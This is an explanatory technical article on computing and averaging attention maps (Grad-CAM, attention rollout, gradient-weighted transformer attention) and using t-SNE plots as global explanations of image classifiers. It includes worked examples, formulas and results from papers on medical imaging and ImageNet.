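# Averaged attention maps and t-SNE embeddings as global explanations of deep networks

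## What the two pictures show and what they are meant to explain

A deep neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on thousands to billions of numbers, called weights. Training adjusts them until the program's outputs fit a set of examples. Nobody can tell what the network has learned by reading its weights, so researchers draw pictures of what happens inside it. Two kinds are common for networks that classify images. One is a heat map over the image, for a single input or averaged over many, meant to mark the regions that mattered for the output. The other is a scatter plot made with t-SNE (t-distributed stochastic neighbour embedding). Each dot stands for one image, and dots for images that the network represents similarly should lie close together.

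### One image inside a network

Birchfield (2026) trains a small network to tell photographs of cats from photographs of automobiles. The network learns from 300 images of each and classifies 86.5% of the test images correctly. The example comes from *Introduction to Computer Vision*, a set of largely AI-written lecture notes with working code.

The network is a chain of layers. The first layer receives the pixels, and each layer computes new numbers from its input and passes them on. The network's early layers are convolutional, which means they slide small filters across the image. Their output is a stack of coarse grids, called channels, that keep the layout of the image. Each channel has high values where the image matches some pattern. After the last convolutional layer, the network reduces each channel to a single number, so a photograph of a cat becomes a list of 16 numbers. That list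 is the photograph's representation at that layer. Other layers have their own representations of the same photograph.

The final layer turns the 16 numbers $h_1, \dots, h_{16}$ into a class score,

$$y = w_1 h_1 + w_2 h_2 + \dots + w_{16} h_{16} + b,$$

where the $w_j$ and $b$ are weights from training. Say that a high score means "cat" and a low one "automobile"; a last step converts the score into a probability. The gradient of the score with respect to some number in the network is the rate at which the score changes when that number changes a little and everything else at the same layer stays put. For the final layer it is simply the weight, $\partial y / \partial h_j = w_j$. For the pixels or an earlier channel, the computer works back through the layers with the chain rule.

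### Local and global explanation

A local explanation describes why the network gave one output for one input, such as why it classified a particular photograph as a cat. A global explanation describes what the network has learned over a whole dataset or a named group of inputs. Franco, Oneto and colleagues (2021) make much the same distinction in *Toward Learning Trustworthily from Data Combining Privacy, Fairness, and Explainability*, and name averaged heat maps and t-SNE plots as their two global explanations of a network that classifies faces.

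*Explaining Neural Networks in Preference Learning* (2026) gives a stricter definition. Let $f$ be the network and $X_{\text{rel}}$ the region of inputs that matters for the task. A global explanation of $f$ is a simple model $T$ that approximates $f$ well across $X_{\text{rel}}$. A local explanation at an input $x^*$ has to approximate $f$ only on the ball $B_r(x^*) = \{x : d(x, x^*) \le r\}$, the inputs within distance $r$ of $x^*$. "Global" is therefore always relative to a region somebody chose, such as all cat photographs or the scans from one hospital. This definition excludes both pictures, because $T$ has to return an output for each input so that we can compare it with $f$, and neither a heat map nor a scatter plot does that. They are global in a looser sense, as summaries of many inputs.

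An averaged heat map is made by computing a heat map for every image in a group and taking the mean at each position. It is meant to show where in the input the evidence for that group lies. *Individual Explanations in Machine Learning Models* (2021) describes the general approach of collecting local knowledge and building a global explanation from it. *A hybrid CNN–BiLSTM network with additive attention for automated four-stage classification* (Deenadayalan, Shantharajah and Ramu, 2026) prints such maps for a network that sorts brain scans into four stages of dementia. Each stage has one mean map on an 8 by 8 grid, and the brighter cells form bands around the fluid-filled ventricles and towards the lower middle of the brain. Because each cell covers 16 by 16 pixels, the paper refers to regions rather than anatomical structures.

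A t-SNE plot shows many inputs together, since a single dot means nothing on its own. The method takes the network's representation of each image (16 numbers in the cat example) and places the images in the plane so that near neighbours stay near. The plot is meant to show which inputs the network treats as alike. It contains no information about positions within the image, so it cannot show whether the cats are grouped because of their ears or because of the carpets under them. An averaged attention map may be bright over the ears, but it does not show which cats the network represents much like automobiles.

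### Two meanings of "attention map"

Authors use "attention map" for two different calculations. One is Grad-CAM, which weights each channel of a convolutional layer by the average gradient of the class score and adds the channels up. Because the calculation uses the class score, a network with a separate score for each class produces different maps of the same photograph for "cat" and "automobile".

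The other calculation is used with transformers, networks that cut the image into square patches and keep a list of numbers, called a token, for each. When a layer mixes information, every token takes a share from every other token. These shares, which sum to one for each receiving token, are the attention weights. A typical map shows the share that one extra token, which summarizes the image, takes from each patch. The map does not use a class score, so it is the same for every class. A patch can also have a large weight but matter little if the information it passes on does not affect the score. Deenadayalan and colleagues, whose network has an attention layer but is not a transformer, explain that attention shows where the model pooled its evidence, whereas Grad-CAM shows where the class score is sensitive to that evidence.

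Much of the literature uses "attention" more loosely. *A Survey on Interpretability in Visual Recognition* (2025) classifies Grad-CAM as an "attention-based" explanation, and *From What to Why, the Growing Need for a Focus Shift* (2022) groups it with similar methods as "post-hoc" attention. *Towards Cellular-Scale Interpretability in Pathology Foundation Models for Biomarker Assessment* (2025), however, distinguishes Grad-CAM, which it uses for convolutional networks, from last-layer attention weights, which it uses for transformers.

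The problem is worst when researchers apply Grad-CAM to a transformer, which has no convolutional channels to weight. Wall, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Grad-CAM for Vision Transformers*, read 175 papers that do this. Of these, 101 (58%) cited only Grad-CAM or related methods designed for convolutional networks, 26 (15%) justified the adaptation or cited earlier work that explicitly made it, and 13 cited no source for the method. For one standard transformer, Wall and colleagues count well over 100 plausible maps, depending on the layer, the place within the layer and the way of weighting. In their maps of one photograph of a terrier, some cover the dog, some cover the surroundings, and some look almost inverted. The corpus comes from one search and three publication outlets, so the percentages may not hold for medical journals. A paper that cites only the original method may still rest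 on a sensible calculation, but its readers can't tell which one.

### Both pictures in a paper on kidney biopsies

In *GloPath*, He, Li and colleagues (2026) present a transformer for images of glomeruli, the tufts of capillaries that filter blood in the kidney. They first trained it without labels on more than a million glomeruli and then adapted it to tasks such as recognising lesions. The article includes Grad-CAM overlays on lesions, maps from single attention heads (parallel units within a layer, each with its own attention weights) and a t-SNE plot. Both kinds of heat map are called "attention maps", but the section on visualization describes only attention weights, summed across the heads, and does not explain how Grad-CAM was computed on a transformer. All the heat maps are of single images, so readers who draw general conclusions about the network must trust that the examples are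 typical.

The authors make a different claim about each picture. GloPath's Grad-CAM overlays cover the lesions more completely than a rival model's, which the authors say lends "mechanistic plausibility" to GloPath's higher accuracy. They conclude from the attention heads that different heads pick up complementary structures: the interior of the glomerulus, its boundary, and the fluorescent deposits. The t-SNE plot shows how GloPath represents a public collection of 2,340 glomeruli, half normal and half sclerotic (scarred), before it is adapted to tell the two apart. The two groups separate clearly for GloPath and one other pathology model, but show no visible boundary for a network with random weights or one trained on everyday photographs. In the discussion, the authors claim that the maps and the plot together give insight into the features "driving model predictions".

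In the one quantitative check, nephrologists drew boxes around the main lesion in 20 glomeruli, ten with crescents and ten with global sclerosis, and He and colleagues compared the attention values inside and outside the boxes. The mean was 0.51 inside and 0.33 outside for the crescents, and 0.49 inside and 0.18 outside for the sclerosis. So in these 20 images the maps are brighter, on average, where a specialist would look. The check doesn't show whether the predictions depend on those regions, because nobody altered a region to see if the output changed.

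Like GloPath, *An evaluation of pathology foundation models with weakly supervised learning* (2026) includes both heat maps of attention weights and t-SNE plots. The paper, on predicting a gene mutation from melanoma slides, gives its t-SNE settings in full. By contrast, He and colleagues give settings for UMAP, a related plotting method, but none for t-SNE in the same section.

### Three claims behind one figure

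A phrase like "driving model predictions" can cover three claims that each need separate evidence: that the information is present in the representation, that the network uses it, and that the network will behave the same way on new data.

Information is present in a representation if someone could recover it from the representation alone. In Birchfield's t-SNE plot, a dot's nearest neighbour has the same label 78% of the time, compared with about 62% for an untrained copy of the network with random weights. Guessing would give 50% with equal classes, so even the untrained network seems to preserve a little information about cats and automobiles. A probe, a small classifier trained on the representations, is a more direct test than a plot, and He and colleagues in effect ran one. They froze GloPath and trained simple classifiers on its representations of the normal and sclerotic glomeruli.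 With a single example of each kind, one of these classifiers reached an area under the ROC curve of 79%, where chance is 50%, which is better evidence that the information is present than the separation in their scatter plot.

Claiming that a network uses some information is stronger than claiming that the information is present in its representation, and the formula for the class score shows why the first does not follow from the second. Suppose that $h_5$ records whether a photograph was taken outdoors, and that $w_5$ is zero. A probe can read "outdoors" off the representation, but the score does not depend on it. To show use, one has to change the information and observe the output. Birchfield does this by training a second network on the same photographs with a small white square in the top-left corner of every automobile. Its accuracy is 98.0% on test images marked in the same way and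 63.0% without the squares. The first network, which was trained without squares, scores 83.5% with them and 86.5% without. The second network relies on the square as a shortcut, which is a feature that predicts the label in the data but is not what the task is about.

Papers often take a figure that shows what information a representation contains and draw conclusions about how the model uses it. *TMacaque-FaceNet* (2026), on recognising wild macaques by their faces, concludes from compact clusters that its model has learned to tell 18 individuals apart. It then treats the overlap between a few of the clusters as the likely explanation of the model's errors. The first conclusion is about what the representation contains and is reasonable enough. The second is a guess about how the classifier uses the representation, and the plot alone cannot confirm it or rule it out.

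Heat maps are a better basis for explanation, at least when they come from Grad-CAM, because a gradient measures how the score responds to a change. But that change is very small and occurs inside the network, which is quite different from removing a feature from the image. *AI-Based Detection of Osteoporosis on Dental Radiographs* (2026) acknowledges that Grad-CAM cannot prove that a feature is causally used and cannot fully exclude shortcuts. In *Multi-Channel Postoperative MRI and Deep Transfer Learning to Distinguish Glioblastoma Recurrence* (2026), the Grad-CAM maps fell on the tumour and the tissue around it even for outcomes that the network predicted no better than chance, so a heat map can be in the right place even when the network has found nothing useful there.

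The claim about new data can fail even when the claim about use is true. Birchfield's second network does use the white square, so its 98.0% is no guide to how it would do on photographs without one. The dementia network of Deenadayalan and colleagues was right on 95.9% of its own test images but only 71.2% of scans from a separate collection. Even the higher figure is unreliable, because accuracy was between 29% and 53% when they retrained the network from three random starting points. The mean maps were bright in anatomically sensible places and revealed neither problem. He and colleagues tested GloPath on 13,749 new glomeruli from routine work at the hospital that supplied the training images. The mean area under the ROC curve was 0.913, about 3% below the result on curated images, though for three types of lesion the fall was between 10% and 15%. They could not have learned this from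 the heat maps or the t-SNE plot.

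## Computing an attention map for one input

For convolutional networks, researchers usually compute attention maps with Grad-CAM, which Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues introduced in *Grad-CAM* (2016). It needs one forward pass and part of a backward pass, and it works on a trained network without changes or retraining. Transformers have no agreed method. Some researchers combine the attention weights of the layers, others adapt Grad-CAM, and several recent methods mix the two approaches.

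### Grad-CAM step by step

The analyst picks a class $c$, whose score is $y^c$, and a convolutional layer. Write $A^k_{ij}$ for the value of the layer's channel $k$ at row $i$ and column $j$ of its grid. A backward pass gives the gradient of the score with respect to each of these values, and Grad-CAM averages the gradient over the $Z$ positions of each channel:

$$\alpha_k^c = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_i \sum_j \frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}.$$

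The weight $\alpha_k^c$ is positive if, on average, more activity in channel $k$ would raise the score for $c$, and negative if it would lower it. Grad-CAM then multiplies each channel by its weight, adds the channels up position by position and sets negative values to zero:

$$L^c_{ij} = \max\Big(0,\ \sum_k \alpha_k^c A^k_{ij}\Big).$$

This map is the size of the layer's grid, often only 7 by 7 or 14 by 14 cells. The last step enlarges it to the image's size by bilinear interpolation, which fills the gaps with smooth blends of neighbouring cells. This interpolation produces the soft contours of published heat maps, which add no detail.

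Take a layer with two channels on a 2 by 2 grid,

$$A^1 = \begin{pmatrix}4&0\\0&0\end{pmatrix},\qquad A^2 = \begin{pmatrix}0&0\\0&2\end{pmatrix},$$

with weights $\alpha_1 = 0.5$ and $\alpha_2 = -1$. The weighted sum and the finished map are

$$0.5\,A^1 - A^2 = \begin{pmatrix}2&0\\0&-2\end{pmatrix},\qquad L = \begin{pmatrix}2&0\\0&0\end{pmatrix}.$$

The bottom-right corner, which counts against the class, is now as dark as the two corners where neither channel was active.

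This can hide strong evidence against the class. If the network averages each channel and passes the averages straight to the final layer, with weights $w_k$ and a constant $b$, the gradient is the same at every position, $\alpha_k = w_k / Z$, and the values of the weighted sum add up to $y - b$. In the example they add up to $2 - 2 = 0$. The evidence for the class and the evidence against it cancel out, but the map shows only one bright corner.

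Selvaraju and colleagues drop the negative values because those positions probably belong to other objects in the image. They tested this choice by using the maps to draw boxes around the labelled objects in ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. The error rate was 59.7% with the zeroing step and 75.0% without it. This is a good reason to drop negative values when trying to find the object, but a weaker one when trying to understand the decision. As a remedy, the same paper proposes computing a second map with the sign of the gradient reversed. In the example, the weights become $-0.5$ and $1$, and the second map is bright only in the bottom-right corner. Printing the two maps side by side takes almost no extra effort.

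Averaging the gradient also loses information. A weight of 0.5 can come from a gradient of 0.5 at all four positions, or from a gradient of 1 at the top right and bottom left and 0 at the other two. In the second case the score does not respond to the 4 in the top-left corner, yet the map is the same. This cannot happen when the channel averages go straight to the final layer, but it can when there are other layers in between.

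An older method, class activation mapping (CAM), works only for networks of the simpler kind. It uses the final layer's weights instead of the gradient, so the map for class $c$ is $M_c = \sum_k w_k^c A^k$. Selvaraju and colleagues show in their appendix that the Grad-CAM and CAM maps for such a network differ only by the constant factor $1/Z$. Rescaling the map removes this factor. To use CAM on any other network, one must change the architecture and retrain. Doing this with VGG-16, a widely used convolutional network, raised its classification error on ImageNet from 30.4% to 33.4%.

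### Choosing a layer and a class score

Attention maps are usually computed from the last convolutional layer. Later layers respond to more abstract patterns, such as parts of objects, and this is the latest layer that still has a spatial grid. When Selvaraju and colleagues computed maps for "tiger cat" from progressively earlier layers of two networks, the maps became steadily worse at picking out the cat. In a 200-layer network, maps from neighbouring layers mostly looked alike, with larger differences where the layers' dimensions change. Anyone preparing a figure can therefore check a few layers around the chosen one, and should name the layer used.

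Later layers give coarser maps. ResNet-50, another common network, reduces an image of 224 by 224 pixels to a 7 by 7 grid, so each cell covers 32 by 32 pixels. Even a 14 by 14 grid can be too coarse. When Selvaraju and colleagues used maps of that size as a starting point for outlining objects, the maps missed some bicycles, probably because the frames are thin.

Combining several layers can give finer maps. *TAME* (Ntrougkas, Gkalelis and Mezaris, 2023) trains a small extra network that merges the channels of three late layers into a map of 28 by 28 or 56 by 56 cells. Its maps don't rely on the gradient of the class score, which the paper describes as noisy and prone to saturation, meaning that it can fall close to zero even where a feature matters. But the extra network is trained to favor small, smooth regions as well as regions that preserve the prediction, so any compactness or smoothness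 in its maps is partly a result of that training.

The class score also needs a decision. Selvaraju and colleagues use the score before the softmax, the step that turns the scores of all classes into probabilities $p_c$ that sum to one. If one uses the probability instead, the gradient becomes

$$\frac{\partial p_c}{\partial A^k_{ij}} = p_c\Big(\frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A^k_{ij}} - \sum_{c'} p_{c'}\frac{\partial y^{c'}}{\partial A^k_{ij}}\Big).$$

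The map now also depends on the other classes, and the gradient shrinks towards zero as $p_c$ approaches one. This map shows what favours $c$ over the other classes, which may be what the analyst wants, but it differs from the map of the score. If the network has a single score, like the cat-and-automobile network, the two maps are identical after rescaling, because the gradient of the probability is a positive multiple of the gradient of the score. Reversing the sign gives the map for "automobile".

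The analyst can compute a map for any class, including one to which the network assigns a very low probability. Selvaraju and colleagues made tiny changes to a photograph of a dog and a cat until VGG-16 gave "airliner" a probability above 0.9999 and the two animals less than $10^{-16}$ each. The Grad-CAM maps for the two animals still fell on the dog and the cat. Selvaraju and colleagues present this as robustness, which in one sense it is, but it also means that a crisp, well-placed map for a class is not evidence that the network gave that class a high probability. For a misclassified image, the maps for the predicted class and the correct label can look quite different, and only the map for the predicted class explains the output.

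### Why a Grad-CAM map gives relative importance only

Before display, most programs rescale each map to run from 0 to 1:

$$L'_{ij} = \frac{L_{ij} - \min L}{\max L - \min L}.$$

Ntrougkas and colleagues rescale their maps this way at the end of their method, for consistency with earlier work. After rescaling, the maps $\begin{pmatrix}2&0\\0&0\end{pmatrix}$ and $\begin{pmatrix}0.02&0\\0&0\end{pmatrix}$ become identical, although the evidence in the first is a hundred times stronger. Every rescaled map has a cell at full brightness, however weak the evidence. If no position has a positive value, the formula divides zero by zero, and the program needs a rule for that case. Saving the raw maps is worthwhile because nobody can recover them from the rescaled ones, and the choice of whether to rescale affects any average taken later.

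Using raw values solves only part of the problem. Once the negative values are removed, the rest no longer add up to the class score, and in networks with several layers after the chosen one, even the full set of values does not add up to it. Raw values also do not show a region's share of the final probability. *CAPE*, a 2024 conference paper by Chowdhury, Liao and colleagues, illustrates the problem with a photograph of a Siberian husky. CAM produces much the same map for "Siberian husky" as for "Alaskan malamute", and subtracting one from the other does not show what determined the classification.

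The obstacle is the order of two operations. The network first averages the CAM values over all positions and then applies the softmax. Applying the softmax at each position and averaging afterwards gives a different answer, so the final probability does not split into one contribution per position. Chowdhury and colleagues' proposal is to change the network so that it does. Let $M_{ijc}$ be the CAM value for class $c$ at position $(i,j)$, including the final layer's constant for that class, and let $\bar M_{ij}$ be its average over all classes. CAPE defines

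$$P_{ijc} = \frac{e^{M_{ijc}}}{\sum_{c'} e^{M_{ijc'}}}\cdot\frac{e^{\bar M_{ij}}}{\sum_{i',j'} e^{\bar M_{i'j'}}}.$$

The first factor is the class probabilities for that position alone, and the second is the position's weight in the image. The new network's probability for class $c$ is the sum of $P_{ijc}$ over all positions, so each cell of the map is the number of percentage points that its position contributes to that probability.

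For the husky photograph, the new network gives 12.8% to the husky and 10.9% to the malamute, a gap of 1.9 points. One region contributes 2.3 points in favour of the husky, and another contributes 1.9 points in favour of the malamute. Together, the five strongest regions on each side account for 1.1 points of the gap. CAM and Grad-CAM maps can't show how many points of such a gap come from particular regions.

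But the trained versions of CAPE were less accurate on ImageNet, at 74.4% to 74.6%, than the original ResNet-50, at 76.1%. Their probabilities are also much flatter than those of the original network, which gave the husky 36.9%. Chowdhury and colleagues warn against using CAPE to explain the original classifier, because the two output layers disagree on a fair number of images. CAPE therefore doesn't suit an auditor who has to explain a network already in use, since it would explain the replacement output layer instead of the original.

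Chowdhury and colleagues also measured how much the maps of the two most likely classes overlap. On ImageNet, the average overlap was 84.4% for CAM and 11.0% for the version of CAPE fitted to an already trained network, which supports the claim that CAPE separates similar classes. The overlap for Grad-CAM in the same table is 100.0%, which is puzzling because ResNet-50 averages its channels before the final layer, so CAM and Grad-CAM should produce identical maps after rescaling. A difference in the code probably explains the gap, so the comparison with Grad-CAM is best left aside.

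### The attention matrix of a transformer

A transformer that cuts a 224-pixel image into patches of 16 by 16 pixels has 196 patch tokens, on a 14 by 14 grid, plus the extra token that summarizes the image, known as the classification token. Each attention head computes three short lists of numbers from every token, called its query, key and value. The better the query of token $i$ matches the key of token $j$, the larger the share that $i$ takes of the value of $j$. With the queries as the rows of a matrix $Q$, the keys as the rows of $K$, and lists of length $d$, the attention matrix is

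$$S = \operatorname{softmax}\Big(\frac{QK^\top}{\sqrt d}\Big).$$

Here $S$ is a $197 \times 197$ matrix. The softmax normalizes each row separately, and row $i$ contains token $i$'s attention weights over all tokens, including itself.

The simplest map averages the last layer's attention matrices across heads. It uses the classification token's row because the class scores depend only on that token. Dropping the token's attention to itself leaves 196 values, which are arranged in the 14 by 14 patch grid and upsampled to the size of the image.

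The weakness of this map is that, by the last layer, a patch token no longer represents only its own patch, because every earlier layer has mixed in information from other tokens. Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, trained a six-layer transformer to predict whether the next verb in a sentence is singular or plural. In the examples they plotted, the attention weights above the third layer were almost uniform, although the network was right 96% of the time.

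### Attention rollout

Abnar and Zuidema's answer, attention rollout, follows the shares back through all layers to the input. An attention layer adds its mixture to the token that was already there, so each token keeps part of its old content. Rollout represents this by mixing the layer's attention matrix half and half with the identity matrix $I$, which stands for a layer that changes nothing. With $S_l$ for the matrix of layer $l$ averaged over its heads, and $n$ layers,

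$$\hat S_l = 0.5\,S_l + 0.5\,I,\qquad R = \hat S_n \cdots \hat S_2\,\hat S_1.$$

Take two tokens and two layers:

$$S_1 = \begin{pmatrix}0.8&0.2\\0.4&0.6\end{pmatrix},\quad S_2 = \begin{pmatrix}0.6&0.4\\0.2&0.8\end{pmatrix},\quad \hat S_1 = \begin{pmatrix}0.9&0.1\\0.2&0.8\end{pmatrix},\quad \hat S_2 = \begin{pmatrix}0.8&0.2\\0.1&0.9\end{pmatrix}.$$

Multiplying with the later layer first gives

$$R = \hat S_2\,\hat S_1 = \begin{pmatrix}0.76&0.24\\0.27&0.73\end{pmatrix}.$$

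If token 1 is the classification token and token 2 is a patch, the 0.24 is the patch's share in the classification token after both layers. This share is the sum of two contributions. The classification token receives 0.1 from the patch in the first layer and retains 0.8 of that in the second, which contributes 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08. In the second layer it also receives 0.2 from the patch token, 0.8 of which is still the patch's own content, which contributes 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16.

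The order of multiplication matters, since the reverse order would give 0.27 instead of 0.24. The order is easy to get wrong because papers number the layers differently. Chefer, Gur and Wolf (2020), in *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization*, write the product with block 1 on the left, but their block 1 is the one nearest the output. They also add the identity without halving, which doubles all the values at each layer but makes no difference once the map is on a scale from 0 to 1. Leaving the identity out altogether raises the patch's share in the example to 0.36.

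To test whether rollout finds the words that matter, Abnar and Zuidema blanked out each word in turn and recorded how much the probability of the correct answer changed. Over 2,000 sentences, the average rank correlation with these changes was 0.29 for the last layer's attention weights and 0.71 for rollout. On a second model, trained to classify sentiment, they compared attention with gradients instead, and both correlations were close to zero (0.09 and 0.13). Rollout can be a clear improvement on the last layer's weights, but evidently not for every model.

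Rollout is also a rough approximation, because it weights the old content and the new mixture equally in every layer of every network, whatever their actual sizes. It also ignores the values and the other computations between attention layers. *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026) therefore treats rollout as a description of how attention passes information along rather than of how the representations change. Like any map made from attention weights alone, a rollout map is the same for every class, and because the weights are never negative, it cannot separate evidence for a class from evidence against it.

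### What averaging over heads hides

Suppose the classification token puts 0.8 of its attention on a cat's ears and none on the carpet in one head, and the reverse in another. Averaging the two heads gives 0.4 for each region, but two heads that each put 0.4 on the ears and 0.4 on the carpet would give the same result. The average therefore does not show whether the heads differ, or which of them the class score depends on.

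Heads often differ. *Transformer Interpretability from Perspective of Attention and Gradient* (2026) recounts that the researchers who introduced the transformer found that heads perform different tasks. He et al. came to a similar view of GloPath's heads, and averaging them would have erased the pattern they wanted to show. Abnar and Zuidema average the heads "for simplicity", but their appendix explains how to examine one head by using its matrix for the layer of interest and averaging the heads only in the layers below. Averaging in those lower layers is reasonable because the network mixes the heads' outputs after each attention step.

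*GMAR* (2025) still produces a single map, but it weights each head using gradients instead of averaging the heads equally, and then runs rollout as before. It argues that equal weights dilute the important heads.

### Weighting attention by the gradient

A more thorough change is to weight every single attention value. Chefer, Gur and Wolf (2021), in *Generic Attention-model Explainability for Interpreting Bi-Modal and Encoder-Decoder Transformers*, take the gradient of the class score with respect to each head's attention matrix, $G_h = \partial y^c / \partial S_h$, and multiply the two position by position (written $\odot$). They set negative products to zero and average what remains over the heads:

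$$\bar S = \operatorname{mean}_h\,\max(0,\ G_h \odot S_h).$$

The relevance matrix $R$ starts as the identity, and each layer from the first to the last updates it by $R \leftarrow R + \bar S R$. The map is again the classification token's row of the final $R$. If the gradient is $+1$ for the attention to the ears in the first head and $-1$ for the attention to the carpet in the second, the ears get 0.4 and the carpet gets 0, whereas plain averaging gave both 0.4. The gradients depend on the class, so different classes have different maps.

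This rule removes negative values before it averages over the heads, so evidence for and against the class at the same patch cannot cancel. If the products are $+0.8$ in one head and $-0.8$ in the other, the patch gets 0.4. *DEX-AR* (2026), which uses the method as a baseline for models that answer questions about images, describes the rule as summing over the heads first and then removing negative values, which gives 0 for the same patch. Implementations that follow different versions of the rule can therefore produce different maps.

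Their 2020 paper describes a more elaborate version that replaces the raw attention values with relevance scores, computed by passing the class score back through all the layers while keeping the total constant. They covered the pixels of ImageNet images step by step, starting with the most relevant, and measured the accuracy of a standard transformer at each step. Average accuracy over the steps was 17.0% with their ordering, 20.1% with rollout and 34.1% with their adaptation of Grad-CAM. Lower accuracy is better here, because it means the map found pixels the network needed. Applying their method to the last layer only gave 18.0%, so most of the improvement comes from the gradients and relevance scores, and little from following attention through every layer.

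That adaptation of Grad-CAM is one of many. Applying Grad-CAM to the transformer's final output fails because only the classification token is used to compute the class scores, so the gradient for every patch token is zero. Chefer and colleagues instead used the last attention layer and treated each head's row for the classification token as a channel. Wall and colleagues report that the software library pytorch-grad-cam uses the tokens just before an attention step and treats each position in a token's list of numbers as a channel. Both methods are called Grad-CAM, but they start from different quantities, so Grad-CAM's poor result in the pixel-covering test applies only to the version Chefer and colleagues used.

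Jo, Jang and Park (2026), in *Decision-Aware Attention Propagation for Vision Transformer Explainability*, combine Grad-CAM with rollout. They compute a Grad-CAM value for each patch, rescale the values to run from 0 to 1, and set the classification token to 1. With $d_i$ for the value of token $i$, and $\tilde S$ for a layer's head-averaged attention matrix plus the identity, their method multiplies the layers' matrices

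$$T_{ij} = \frac{\tilde S_{ij}\,d_i d_j}{\sum_k \tilde S_{ik}\,d_i d_k}$$

in the same order as rollout. They argue that using both $d_i$ and $d_j$ favours links where both tokens matter to the class. But $d_i$ appears in every term of the row, so it cancels whenever it is not zero, and only the token that supplies the information makes a difference. A patch with a Grad-CAM value of zero also gets zero in the final map, whatever its attention weights. The method is in effect rollout with a Grad-CAM filter, and it inherits whichever adaptation of Grad-CAM supplies the values.

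Jo and colleagues compared methods on 800 ImageNet images and four sizes of transformer. In one of their tests they reveal an image bit by bit, the most important regions first, and average the network's confidence along the way. A higher score is better:

| Method | Tiny | Small | Base | Large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention rollout | 0.533 | 0.583 | 0.654 | 0.694 |
| GMAR | 0.531 | 0.578 | 0.653 | 0.686 |
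| Chefer and colleagues' 2020 method | 0.542 | 0.643 | 0.703 | 0.632 |
| Jo and colleagues' method | 0.510 | 0.696 | 0.755 | 0.798 |

The ranking changes with the size of the model. Jo and colleagues' method is the worst of the four on the smallest transformer and the best on the other three. The 2020 method does better than rollout on three sizes and worse on the largest. GMAR is no better than plain rollout on any of the four models, and its maps barely change with the class. On a measure of how much the maps for the two leading classes differ, both GMAR and rollout score 0.000 on all four models. Weighting whole heads by their gradients was evidently not enough to make the map depend on the class.

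## Averaging maps over a group of inputs

Write $M_i(p)$ for the value at position $p$ in the map of input $i$. The averaged map of a group of $n$ inputs is

$$\bar M(p) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} M_i(p).$$

The formula is simple, but before applying it the analyst has to choose the group, align the inputs so that $p$ refers to the same thing in all of them, and put the maps on a common scale. Afterwards the analyst should report how much the individual maps vary and, if there are two groups, test whether their means differ by more than chance. The steps are the same for Grad-CAM, attention weights and other kinds of heat map. Several well-documented examples from research on faces and brain scans use these other kinds.

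### Choosing the group

The mean map can differ depending on whether the group is all images labelled cat, all images that the network classified as cat, or only the cats that it classified correctly. Böhle, Eitel and colleagues (2019), in *Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation for Explaining Deep Neural Network Decisions*, trained a convolutional network to tell brain scans of Alzheimer's patients from those of healthy people. They averaged the heat maps separately for correct and wrong decisions within each diagnosis. The mean map for healthy people whom the network mistook for patients was bright in generally the same places as the map for real patients, but fainter. Averaging over all the healthy people would have hidden this.

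All these maps explained the score for Alzheimer's. If each map had explained whichever class the network predicted, two groups could have had different means just because their maps explained different scores.

A group can contain several inputs from the same source. *Skull-stripping induces shortcut learning in MRI-based Alzheimer's disease classification* (Tinauer, Sackl and colleagues, 2025) uses 990 scans from 159 patients, about six per patient. If the maps are averaged over all scans, a patient with ten scans counts ten times as much as a patient with one. Averaging each patient's maps first, and then averaging across patients, gives every patient the same weight.

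The analyst also needs to decide whether to include Grad-CAM maps that are zero everywhere in the average. If 20 of 100 maps are blank and the other 80 have the value 0.5 at some position, the mean there is 0.4 with the blank maps and 0.5 without them. Either choice is defensible as long as the caption gives the number of blank maps.

### Bringing the inputs into register

In a folder of ordinary cat photographs, the same grid cell may contain an ear in one image and a sofa in the next, so the average map mostly shows where photographers tend to place cats. *Towards the Visualization of Aggregated Class Activation Maps* (Cherepanov, Sessler and colleagues, 2023) therefore restricts averaging to "semantically structured" data, in which each position always holds the same kind of information, and gives images as the counterexample. The paper uses network packets, whose headers have a fixed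 order of fields. Readings from a fixed set of sensors also qualify, as do faces and brain scans once they are aligned.

Registration software deforms each brain scan to match a standard brain, so that a given coordinate falls in roughly the same structure in everyone. Böhle et al. and Tinauer et al. registered all their scans before training, so the resulting maps were already aligned. If a network was trained on unaligned images, it is safer to compute the maps on the original images and align the maps afterwards, because the network may behave differently on deformed inputs.

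John, Balasubramanian and Jawahar (2021), in *Canonical Saliency Maps*, average maps over photographs of faces. They cover one small patch of a photograph at a time and record how far the network's confidence falls. Using a three-dimensional face model fitted to the photograph, they copy each fall in confidence to the matching point on a standard frontal face. The model's points crowd together at the sides of the frontal face, where the surface curves away, so adding up the values made the sides too bright and left the nose dark. They corrected this by dividing each pixel's total by the number of times a patch had covered it.

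They also compared three mean maps: one without alignment, one from photographs aligned by a few facial landmarks, and one with the full procedure. To score a mean map, they darkened the regions it highlighted and measured how the network's confidence changed. The fully aligned map did best on all their measures.

Even good registration leaves some differences between people. Tinauer and colleagues point out that deforming a scan to fit a standard brain does not fully correct for atrophy, the shrinkage of brain tissue, which varies by region in Alzheimer's disease. Groups with different amounts of atrophy are therefore aligned slightly differently, and this may cause a difference between their mean maps near the edge of a structure.

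### Putting the maps on a common scale

In a group of ten maps, one might have the value 10 at place A and zero elsewhere, while the other nine have the value 1 at place B and zero elsewhere.

| Treatment of the maps | Mean at A | Mean at B |
|---|---|---|
| None (raw values) | 1.0 | 0.9 |
| Divide each map by its own maximum | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Divide all maps by 10 | 0.1 | 0.09 |

A single input makes A the brightest place in the raw mean. Scaling each map to a maximum of 1 makes B nine times as bright as A, whereas dividing all the maps by the same number would leave A brightest. The raw mean shows where the group's total evidence is greatest, and the scaled mean shows where the evidence lies in a typical input. If the caption doesn't state the scaling, readers can't tell which of these the figure shows.

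Raw values are only worth averaging if they mean the same thing in every input. They don't if the maps explain a probability $p$ instead of a score. In a network with a single score, the gradient of $p$ is the gradient of the score multiplied by $p(1-p)$. This factor is 0.25 at $p = 0.5$ and 0.0099 at $p = 0.99$, so an image with an uncertain prediction can count 25 times as much as one with a nearly certain prediction.

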